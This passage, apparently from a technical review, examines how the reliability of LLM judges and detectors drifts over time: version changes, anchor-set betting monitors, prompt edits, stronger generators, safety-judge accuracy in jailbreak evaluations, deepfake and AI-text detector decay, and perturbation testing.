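Once the team knows the floor, it can work out how much of the disagreement between an old and a new judge is due to the change. Suppose the old judge accepts a certain item with probability p and the new judge accepts it with probability q, and that separate calls are independent. Two calls to the old judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two calls to the new judge with probability 2q(1 − q). One call to each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

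(p − q)²

Subtracting the average of the two versions' noise floors from the disagreement between the versions therefore gives the average squared change in an item's probability of acceptance. The result is zero only if no item's probability has changed.

For example, suppose the old judge disagrees with itself on 8% of items, the new one on 4%, and the two disagree with each other on 9%. The two self-disagreement rates average 6%, so the update accounts for only three of the nine points. Even those three might be due to chance, because with 300 items the standard error of the 9% figure alone is about 1.7 points. If the team had run each version only once, it would have seen the 9% but couldn't have told how much of it came from the update.

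Differences between real versions can be far above the floor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of a model and its successor.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
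| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. A school that changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would have seen scores drop by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of human scores. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the serving software, as well as in the models, may have contributed to the shifts.

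Agreement with human graders changed along with average scores in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only the average scores would shift. A team that tracks only agreement might therefore notice an update, but it would learn less about what changed. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a simple test on the differences between their scores detected the 133-point shift almost every time. A test based on agreement detected it 77% of the time and did not show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

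That 20-essay test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. It works with so few essays because it compares each essay's scores before and after the update, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. The remaining variation is in how much the update changed each essay's score, with a standard deviation between 47 and 104 points depending on the pair. Even at the low end of that range, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points, too large to reliably detect the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions. With 100 essays, the standard error falls below 5, and Sunkavalli detected that shift 99% of the time with about that many.

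A paired comparison requires scores from the old version, which a team may not be able to get later. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. A team should therefore have its judge score an anchor set, preferably several times, while the judge is still available, and keep the results.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

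The comparison above assumes that the team knows when the judge changed. Often it knows only that its product's scores have fallen, which could mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has become harsher. For this situation, Yitao Li designed the method in *Who Drifted*, which uses two monitors. The main monitor tracks the product's scores, using the judge's marks on a sample of outputs to correct a cheaper judge's marks on all of them. The second monitor tracks only the judge, by having it repeatedly score the same anchor items.

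Before monitoring starts, the team picks a set of items and has people score them on each rubric, such as helpfulness or correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the items nor the human scores will change after that. During monitoring, after every few ordinary items, the current judge scores an anchor chosen at random. If y is the judge's score and h is the human one, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

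A gap of 0.5 means the judge gave the same score as the human, and a lower value means the judge was harsher. The baseline, q, is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. It doesn't have to be 0.5, because the method detects a change in the judge, not a bad judge. Changes to the product can't affect g, because the product's outputs never enter the anchor set.

To decide whether g has moved away from q, Li uses a betting process. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

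1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the new score. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, and multiplies by 1 + λ(g − q). If the judge hasn't changed, g is equal to q on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can expect to make money. If the judge has become harsher, the first gambler's wealth tends to grow exponentially.

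By Ville's inequality, if the game is fair, the probability that a gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, no matter how long the game lasts or how often someone checks. High wealth is therefore evidence that the game is not fair. With five rubrics and two directions, there are ten gamblers. If the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100, each has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and together they have at most a 10% chance. In general, the threshold is twice the number of rubrics divided by the false-alarm rate the team will accept.

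In an example without noise, the baseline is 0.50 and every anchor has a gap of 0.45 after an update, meaning the judge now scores each one 0.10 lower relative to the human. The bet is 2, the largest the method allows at this baseline, so each anchor multiplies the first gambler's wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. The wealth is 97 after 48 anchors and 107 after 49, so the alarm goes off at the 49th. If the judge scores one anchor for every five ordinary items, the alarm takes 245 ordinary items. A shift half as large would take 475.

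Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so always betting the maximum would be too risky. At a bet of 2, a single anchor with a gap of 1 would permanently reduce the first gambler's wealth to zero. The method therefore sets each bet from the earlier gaps, betting more when those gaps have consistently been in the same direction.

### Deciding whether to blame the judge or the product

A harsher judge also lowers the scores that it gives the product, so both monitors may raise an alarm. If the main one does so first, the team could end up rolling back a perfectly good product. Li's rule therefore waits for a guard window of W items after a main alarm before giving a verdict:

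- If the anchor alarm goes off before the window closes, or goes off when there has been no main alarm at all, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm goes off and the anchors are still silent when the window closes, the verdict is that the system has changed.
- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing has changed.

If the judge and the product have both got worse, the rule still gives the first verdict, "judge", because the main monitor's evidence depends on a judge that the team can no longer trust. The team has to recalibrate the judge before it can tell whether the product has got worse.

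Li tested the method on two collections with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each experiment had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300 items in each stream. The main set-up had 200 anchors, and the judge scored one anchor for every five stream items.

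The first change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li calls this a silent version bump, though moving from a Pro to a Flash model is arguably more than a routine update. The new judge was slightly more lenient on most rubrics. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and never attributed it to the system. The 60 detections on HelpSteer2 probably include two runs where the alarm went off before the change, since a separate comparison of detection methods, which appears to exclude such early alarms, gives the rate as 97%.

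The second change kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, under which it could give the top score only to flawless work and had to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The third change artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with some noise. The table compares the median detection times on HelpSteer2 with those from the noiseless calculation for the rubric that shifted most, assuming a baseline of 0.50 and the maximum bet.

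| Change to the judge | Largest average shift | Noiseless estimate | Median in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drop | −0.25 | 105 items | 120 items |
| Stricter prompt | −0.152 | 165 items | 370 items |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.072 | 335 items | 498 items |

The estimate is close for the artificial drop but too optimistic for the real changes, probably because they affected some anchors much more than others and the method had to bet cautiously. It is still a quick way to check whether a plan could work at all. When Li used 50 anchors and had the judge score only one for every 20 items, the method detected the change to Flash in just 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. This is expected, because a stream then had only 45 anchor scores after the change, and detection on HelpSteer2 would take 67 even by the noiseless calculation.

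With a harsher judge, having too few anchors is in one respect worse than having none, because the method gives a confident wrong answer. After the artificial drop, the main alarm usually went off first, and the guard window closed before the sparse anchors could respond. As a result, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge had changed, and in 58 of 60 such runs on TL;DR. The main set-up made this mistake in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

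The change to Flash couldn't have produced this mistake, because the main monitor tests only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. As Li points out, the absence of the mistake in that experiment is therefore weak evidence for the method. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers the product's scores. Li ran it 60 times alone and 60 times together with a real decline in the product, and counted how often the verdict wrongly attributed the drop to the system alone.

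| Guard window | HelpSteer2, wrong verdicts out of 120 | TL;DR, wrong verdicts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

TL;DR did better because the stricter prompt lowered its scores more, so the change showed up in the anchors sooner. (The paper's text gives the perfect result as 240 out of 240, but its table covers 120 runs.) A wider window requires no extra anchors, but the team waits longer to learn of a real problem with the product. It also doesn't help the main monitor detect such problems. When only the product had changed, that monitor detected the decline in 56 of 60 runs on TL;DR but only 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2.

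### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A simpler approach is to compare the judge's recent gaps with the baseline using an ordinary significance test, repeated whenever a new score arrives. Li describes this rolling z-test as the usual industry practice. On streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with about 3% for the betting process.

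A 5% significance level applies to a single test at a time chosen in advance. Running many tests and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely. With independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 75% after 27 tests. Li's streams allowed up to 240 tests, but these were far from independent because each rolling window shared most of its data with the one before, which kept the false-alarm rate below 100%. The z-test also appeared to detect real changes in the judge very quickly, but in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs it had raised its alarm before the change occurred.

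A team can also control false alarms by, for example, setting a higher threshold using streams known to contain no change. Li did this with a classical change detector, the Page–Hinkley test. Its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3%, but it detected the change to Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR. The betting process did better without any calibration streams. Its guarantee also has no time limit, which suits a monitor that may run for months.

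### Changes that the anchors miss

The anchor monitor tracks an average, and a judge can change many of its scores without changing their average. On the correctness rubric of HelpSteer2, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores averaged only 0.008 lower than its predecessor's, but 30% of the items received a different score. Across all rubrics and both changes of judge, the share of items that kept exactly the same score ranged from 26% to 84%. The betting process responds to changes that mostly go in one direction, so it misses changes that cancel out.

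This matters especially for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. A false accept has a rescaled gap of 1, a false reject 0, and a correct verdict 0.5. Suppose half of the anchors are good, and an update raises both error rates from 5% to 25%. J falls from 0.90 to 0.50, but the additional false accepts raise the average gap by exactly as much as the additional false rejects lower it, so no gambler can expect to profit. Running the process separately on good and bad anchors prevents this cancellation, because the average gap then tracks the false-reject rate on the good anchors and the false-accept rate on the bad ones.

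A change can also be limited to inputs that the anchors hardly represent. Li pools anchors from all topics, because splitting them up would leave few per topic and require a higher threshold. Suppose that 10% of the anchors involve code, and that an update lowers the judge's scores by 0.25 on code but nowhere else. The average shift across the anchors is only 0.025, and even without noise the alarm would need 187 anchors, or 935 items, to go off, which is more than the 900 items left in Li's streams after the change. If none of the anchors involve code, the alarm will go off only by chance. Old anchors can also become unrepresentative as the product changes, so somebody has to maintain the set. If people's standards change, the frozen human scores won't reflect it.

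These tests also differ from live use. Li replayed stored scores, one per item from each judge, so an unchanged judge always gave identical scores. A live judge's scores for the same item can vary even when the judge hasn't changed. Some of the item-level disagreement between versions may be this noise, and one score per version isn't enough to tell. Noise also affects the baseline. Li could calculate the original judge's average exactly, but a team that scores each anchor once with a noisy judge gets only an estimate. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the unchanged judge will keep differing slightly from its baseline, and a betting test that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

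### A new prompt makes a new instrument

Editing a judge's prompt changes the verifier, just as replacing the model does, even if the provider and model ID stay the same. Li's stricter prompt shifted helpfulness scores by −0.152, more than twice as far as replacing the model did (+0.064). Yet teams often edit a prompt to fix an ambiguity or tidy up its format, and keep adding the new scores to the same chart.

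*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, by Yuchen Zhu, reports an extreme case. ChatGPT scored the same eight stored outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0.0 out of 10 under the first version, 8.0 under the second and 10.0 under the third. Under the first prompt, the judge decided that all eight outputs lacked the required structure, and under the other two it decided that none did. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the system had improved greatly, although its outputs had not changed. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps are, and Zhu presents them as a single overlapping slice of a larger evaluation.

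Even edits that should be neutral can change a verifier's judgments. In an early version of their first campaign, Zhu and Zhang had the model answer with the letter A or B, then swapped which letter stood for "correct". The ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632, because the model's preference for one letter was about as strong as its response to the solutions. To correct for this, they asked every question both ways and averaged the results. Sunkavalli reworded a grading rubric without changing its meaning and checked whether the judges kept the same order from harshest to most lenient. The order mostly held in Portuguese (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56).

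The team controls prompt edits, so it doesn't need to detect them afterward. It can run the old and new prompts side by side on the anchor set, compare the difference with the noise floor, and keep the old prompt ready in case the new one is worse. Zhu recommends treating edits as migrations in this way, and never pooling scores from different versions of a judge prompt. The anchor monitor also needs a new baseline after each edit, or it will flag a change the team already knows about.

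Recalibration can partly correct a long-running chart. For the update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each version separately, and the false decline of 133 points shrank to about zero on average. Individual verdicts are harder to correct. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but were failed by Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 essays reduced that to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% that should have failed, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

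## How much reliability does a fixed verifier lose when its inputs change?

A fixed verifier can become less reliable when its inputs change, for example because a team adopts a stronger generator, users ask harder questions, or a company releases a new image model. Training a generator to pass the verifier causes further problems, but reliability can fall without it. Measured losses range from none to nearly all of the verifier's reliability, and often only one of the two error rates gets worse.

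### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator answered each problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged a sample of eight answers per problem without seeing the reference answer.

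The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. On harder problems, verifiers recognised fewer of the correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejects on hard problems, its written reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution.

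A stronger generator mainly raised the false-accept rate. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain the increase, because the comparison used one wrong answer from each generator on every problem. The verifier's J on Qwen3-32B's answers could be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one.

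Wrong answers from weak generators contain contradictions or arithmetic errors, or stop before reaching a final answer. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

Faulty answer keys may also contribute a little. Suppose 1% of correct answers are marked wrong. The share of answers marked wrong that are really correct is then about 0.2% for a generator that is right 20% of the time, and about 8% for one that is right 90% of the time. Even 8% is far too small to explain a fall of 51 points.

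A team that tracks only accuracy could miss this loss. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers from either generator, and the team replaces a generator that is right 30% of the time with one that is right 80%. The table combines these invented figures with the measured false-accept rates.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 32% | 83% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 76% | 79% |
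| J | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Right answers before filtering | 30% | 80% |
| Right answers among those accepted | 56% | 82% |

The verifier's accuracy rises, but filtering now improves the answers by two points instead of 26. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-4o filtered answers to 181 fairly easy maths problems. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to remove.

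A better verifier doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o improved the results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, both with strong generators and on very hard problems. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict also caught fewer errors as the generators became stronger. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates won't carry over to current models.

### Harder to judge, or just unfamiliar?

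New outputs might be harder for any verifier to judge, or they might just differ from this verifier's training data. Retraining can fix only the second problem.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, offer a way to separate the two. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, where both answers came from the same generator. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, the older and weaker generators were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the newer and stronger ones 42% to 50%. Three base models and three training methods gave nine kinds of judge. Two of the measures are:

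- FutureProof, the accuracy of a judge trained on old outputs when it judges new ones, minus its accuracy on old ones.
- RefreshAdvantage, the accuracy on new outputs of a judge trained on new outputs, minus that of a judge trained on old ones.

FutureProof was negative for all nine judges, meaning that each did worse on new outputs than on the old ones it was trained on. This would also happen if the new outputs were harder for any judge. RefreshAdvantage, which estimates how much performance retraining would recover, was positive for all nine and reached 7.6 points for the largest judge.

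In the reverse test, judges trained on the stronger generators' outputs did worse on the weaker generators' outputs in eight of the nine cases. Difficulty alone would not explain this if strong outputs are harder to judge, so familiarity must play a part. But the losses were smaller in this direction, which suggests that difficulty matters too.

### Which inputs does the verifier fail on?

To find losses that an average hides, a team can divide the inputs into slices, for example by generator or topic, and measure the accuracy on each one. The lowest is the worst-slice accuracy. When slices are small, one of them will usually look bad by chance. If a verifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 slices, and the team tests 50 items per slice, the worst slice will score about 82% on average. The team should test the worst slice again on new items before acting on the result.

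*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports slice accuracy for safety judges, which researchers use to count how often an attack gets a model to write something harmful. The research team sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both directly and through four kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale, where a score of three or more counted as harmful. The team then compared four judges with the human labels on 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack.

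The judges' average accuracy was barely better than chance (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). It varied with the combination of attack and model, and with the category of harm. For direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On the Llama model's outputs, the AUC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. One of the attacks uses a judge's scores to guide its search, but direct requests do not, so optimisation against a judge can't fully explain the low accuracy.

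These figures don't apply to attack outputs in general, because people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This restriction was meant to save money, since most attacks fail and produce obvious refusals. People judged 1,437 of the labelled outputs (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages by mistake.

One judge had therefore already wrongly flagged every harmless output in the audit, and other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. A first judge flags 400 of the harmful outputs and 1,450 of the harmless ones, so 22% of its flags are right, as in the audit. A second judge wrongly flags 60% of those 1,450 harmless outputs, but only 5% of the other 8,050. Its false-reject rate is 13% over all harmless outputs, but 60% in an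 audit that labels only what the first judge flagged. If it also catches 70% of the harmful outputs in that audit, its accuracy on a balanced sample from the audit is 55%.

The near-chance result shows that the four judges are poor at correcting StrongREJECT's false alarms, but they might do better on a random sample of outputs. The false alarms still matter a lot in practice, because some attacks try a request up to 10,000 times and count as successful if the judge flags any one output.

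The audit also can't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. In the example, the 100 harmful outputs that the first judge passed would never reach a human labeller. For the other four judges, the audit can count misses only among harmful outputs that StrongREJECT caught. Those are probably easier to catch, so the estimated false-accept rates are likely too low.

The same limit applies to the paper's corrected attack success rates, which multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. But the correction removes false alarms without adding harmful responses the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate.

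The research team proposes making evaluations more reliable by using only the 41 request types that judges handled best, where accuracy averaged 70%. Judges probably did well on some of these types by luck, so accuracy would likely fall on new outputs.

### Can confidence reveal the loss?

Measuring accuracy requires labels, which teams often lack for new inputs. They do have the verifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If confidence fell as much as accuracy, a team could detect the loss without labelling anything.

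Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested this on a toxicity classifier. A language model turned each of 10,000 online comments into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings, froze it, and then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. (If "the verifier" includes the language model, such an update would count as instrument drift instead of input shift.)

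They used two measures of misplaced confidence. For the expected calibration error, they sorted the verdicts into bins by confidence and compared each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. The confident-error rate is the share of the classifier's errors made with a confidence of at least 0.8.

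With enough noise, AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Average confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, so anyone who trusted it would have expected 73% of the verdicts to be right. Calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6%.

The paper gives a confident-error rate of 72%, which doesn't fit its other figures. It reports that 38.4% of the test items received a wrong verdict with high confidence. At 51.7% accuracy, 48.3% of the verdicts are wrong, so the confident-error rate should be about 79%. The figures may come from different noise levels.

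A larger problem is the size of the noise. The paper describes noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 as a change of about one degree in the direction of an embedding. Each embedding has length 1, but the noise is added separately to each of its 896 coordinates, so its typical length is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. A one-degree turn would require noise of only about 0.0006 per coordinate. The reported AUC of 0.4975 comes from noise of 0.028, which turns the embedding by about 40 degrees. With noise of 0.01, which turns it by about 17 degrees, AUC fell by less than 5%. The classifier was therefore far less fragile than the paper claims.

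In another version of the experiment, the researchers added the same short vector to every embedding. In this version, a magnitude of 0.02 does correspond to about "one degree". Adding the same vector to every input shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it should hardly change. But the paper reports that AUC also fell to around chance in this version, at the largest magnitude tested, and doesn't explain why.

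All of this drift is synthetic, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real changes in embeddings as an open question. A team can measure those changes by running an anchor set through the old and new language models, which also shows whether the classifier still works. The warning about confidence holds regardless of the noise's scale, because a linear classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, and noise can push an input far onto the wrong side.

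### How quickly do detectors of AI-generated content age?

Detectors of AI-generated media face new generators every few months. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained and tested detectors on two versions of DeepSpeak, a video collection. The first version appeared in August 2024, and its makers generated version 2.0 in April 2025.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Real videos passed | AUC |
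|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 98.7% | 97.3% | 0.997 |
| Older | Newer | 64.2% | 95.8% | 0.902 |
| Newer | Newer | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.998 |
| Newer | Older | 97.8% | 75.8% | 0.945 |

The older detector's false-accept rate rose from 1.3% to 35.8% on the newer videos, while its false-reject rate hardly changed. Better fakes are only one possible cause. About half of the newer fakes were "avatar" videos made from a single still image, a type missing from the older collection. The two test sets also showed different people and shared none of the exact fake-making tools. The newer detector lost accuracy on the older videos too, which better deepfakes can't explain.

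Richings and colleagues also report that the older detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 70%. The 70% figure depends on the share of test videos that were fake. According to the paper, 43% of the newer test videos were fake, which would give an accuracy of 82%, but the reported accuracy and precision imply that about 83% were fake.

A team might want to express such a result as a rate:

loss per unit of shift = (reliability before − reliability after) / size of the shift

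Loss of reliability is hard to express as a rate. The share of fakes caught fell by 34.5 points, which is 5.8 points a month if the newer techniques are six months more recent, as the paper describes them. Over the eight months between August and April, it would be 4.3 points a month. A single rate is also misleading when the loss is sudden. In the embedding experiment, AUC barely moved until the noise reached 0.01 and had fallen to chance by 0.028.

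Even detectors trained on the same data can lose reliability at very different rates as new generators appear. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors on 33 image and video generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. It reports average AUCs for all 33 and for the newest 14, and the average for the other 19 can be calculated from these.

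| Detector | AUC, 19 older generators | AUC, 14 newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |

SPAI's AUC did not drop on the newer generators but was still the lowest of any detector there, so a small loss alone does not make a detector the best choice. DINO-MAC and B-Free had nearly equal AUCs over all 33 generators (0.915 and 0.916), and only splitting the results by date shows that DINO-MAC is weaker than B-Free on recent generators.

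Other studies of images and video also find that detectors get worse over time, but at different rates. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025), which tests detectors on generators in order of release, even the best training strategy fell to random guessing within three steps. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a much smaller decline. On images from recent generators, a detector frozen in November 2025 had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.902 for the latest version. The latest version had trained on images from those generators, so the six-point difference measures something similar to Singh and colleagues' RefreshAdvantage. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked AI-generated images in real-world misinformation from 2023 to 2025. Detectors became less likely to catch these images but no more likely to flag authentic ones, so a team that monitored only false alarms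 would have missed the decline, as with the deepfake videos.

A text detector's reliability can change between versions of the model that wrote the text. In *WaveDetect* (2026), the AUC of a detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, varied by as much as 0.55 across several versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the AUC of another detector, RADAR, varied by 0.03. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of language models as both writers and detectors. The second-generation detectors were about 62% accurate on text from the first two generations and 58% on text from the third.

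One detector in *LLMTrace* (2025) did better on text from newer generators than from older ones, whereas some other studies find newer generators harder to detect. This is probably because its training data included many recent commercial models and few old, small ones, and the paper warns against attributing the trend to recency. A generator's release date may matter less than whether the detector was trained on similar text.

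*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were about as accurate at judging the authorship of 200 stories from after their training cutoffs as they were with other fiction. This is good evidence that they weren't relying on memorised stories. But the AI-written prose in the test came from the same two models, so the result doesn't show how well they would do on text from newer generators.

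A change of subject matter can reduce a detector's reliability more than a change in the model that generated the text. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested the commercial AI-text detector Pangram 4 on proofs by five frontier models. Its developer reports a detection rate above 99%, from an evaluation that excluded mathematical prompts. Given the LaTeX source of the proofs, the detector flagged only 36% of them. Much of the loss came from the threshold. When Huang and colleagues reset it to flag 0.1% of human-written passages, the detection rate rose to 88%. With text extracted from PDFs, which garbles formulas, the same adjustment raised the rate only from 32% to 66%, because the scores separated AI-written from human-written text less well. The new threshold is uncertain, because 0.1% of the 3,000 human passages they used is only three.

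They also measured how well a detector works on a generator left out of its training data. For four of the frontier models, they trained a smaller version of their own detector without that model's passages. The share of that model's proofs that the detector caught was unchanged for one model and fell by 7 to 12 percentage points for the other three.

### Summarising reliability over time

Malware researchers have dealt with ageing detectors for longer. *TESSERACT* (2018) introduced a summary measure called Area Under Time, and Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied it to a larger dataset in an extended version of the paper. If P₁ to P_N are a detector's scores in N successive periods, then

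Area Under Time = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

This is the average height of the line that joins the scores. Any score between 0 and 1 will do, such as accuracy.

Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All the training data must be older than all the test data, the good and bad items in each test period must come from that same period, and the share of bad items must be realistic. Ordinary cross-validation breaks the first condition because it splits the data at random, so a detector can train on items newer than the ones it is tested on. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) follows the same principle, using a benchmark that arranges 36 image generators in order of release.

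Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, scored much lower when tested on apps newer than those it was trained on. Kan and colleagues measured its F1, which combines precision with the share of malware caught. In cross-validation, its F1 was 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its F1 over that period, summarized as Area Under Time, was 0.50.

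A single average can't show when the loss happened. Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 give an Area Under Time of 0.825, the same as a steady score of 0.825, although perhaps only the declining detector needs replacing. The measure also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, so a final score of 0.30 instead of 0.60 would lower the result by only 0.05.

Kan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can hide what happens in particular periods, as it does in their own data. Drebin's Area Under Time was 0.75 for the first three months of testing, 0.31 for months 25 to 27, 0.55 for months 43 to 45 and 0.14 for the last three. A neural network using the same features scored almost the same as Drebin over the four years, 0.49, but did better in the second year and worse in the third.

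## Does the verdict survive changes that should not matter?

A new generator or a new subject changes what a verifier has to judge. Extra line breaks or a renamed variable usually don't, so the verdict should stay the same. Perturbation testing measures whether it does. A tester starts with a list of edits and a set of items that have reference labels, and then:

1. confirms that each edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged;
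2. runs the verifier on the original and on every edited version;
3. counts the wrong verdicts and the changed ones.

These counts give the flip rate of each edit, the mean accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right), and the worst-case accuracy (the share of items for which every verdict is right).

Suppose a team tests 100 items, each in its original form and four edited versions, and 50 of the 500 verdicts are wrong. Mean accuracy is 90% regardless of which verdicts are wrong, but the other two figures can vary a lot depending on how the errors are spread across items.

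| Where the 50 errors fall | Mean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items, wrong in all five versions | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Fifty items, each wrong in one version (ten per version) | 90% | 50% | 20% |

The first verifier gets the same ten items wrong in all five versions. The second gets every item right in at least four of the five, so a majority vote would remove all its errors.

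Language-model judges change some verdicts even when the input is identical, so an edit doesn't cause every flip that follows it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) therefore subtracts the judge's rate of self-disagreement from the flip rate and calls the remainder the excess flip rate. Noise also lowers worst-case accuracy. A judge with an independent 2% chance of error on each call will be right on all five calls for 90% of items, but on all 20 calls for only 67%. A fair baseline for worst-case accuracy across edited versions of an item is the same judge's worst-case accuracy on an equal number of identical copies.

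Another baseline is an edit that adds text with no bearing on quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a neutral note for this. The odds of a flipped verdict were 18.3 times as high for edits to sentiment as for the note, and 3.1 to 6.7 times as high for appeals to authority. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities, so if the note flipped 2% of verdicts, edits to sentiment would flip about 27%.

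### Edits that should change the verdict

A verifier that accepts everything never changes its verdict, so a tester also needs edits that change which verdict is correct. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of answers in health conversations, one meant to satisfy a rubric and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

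That figure also limits J, the gap between how often the judge accepts good and bad outputs. If a is the share of pairs in which the judge accepts only the good answer, and b the share in which it accepts only the bad one, then

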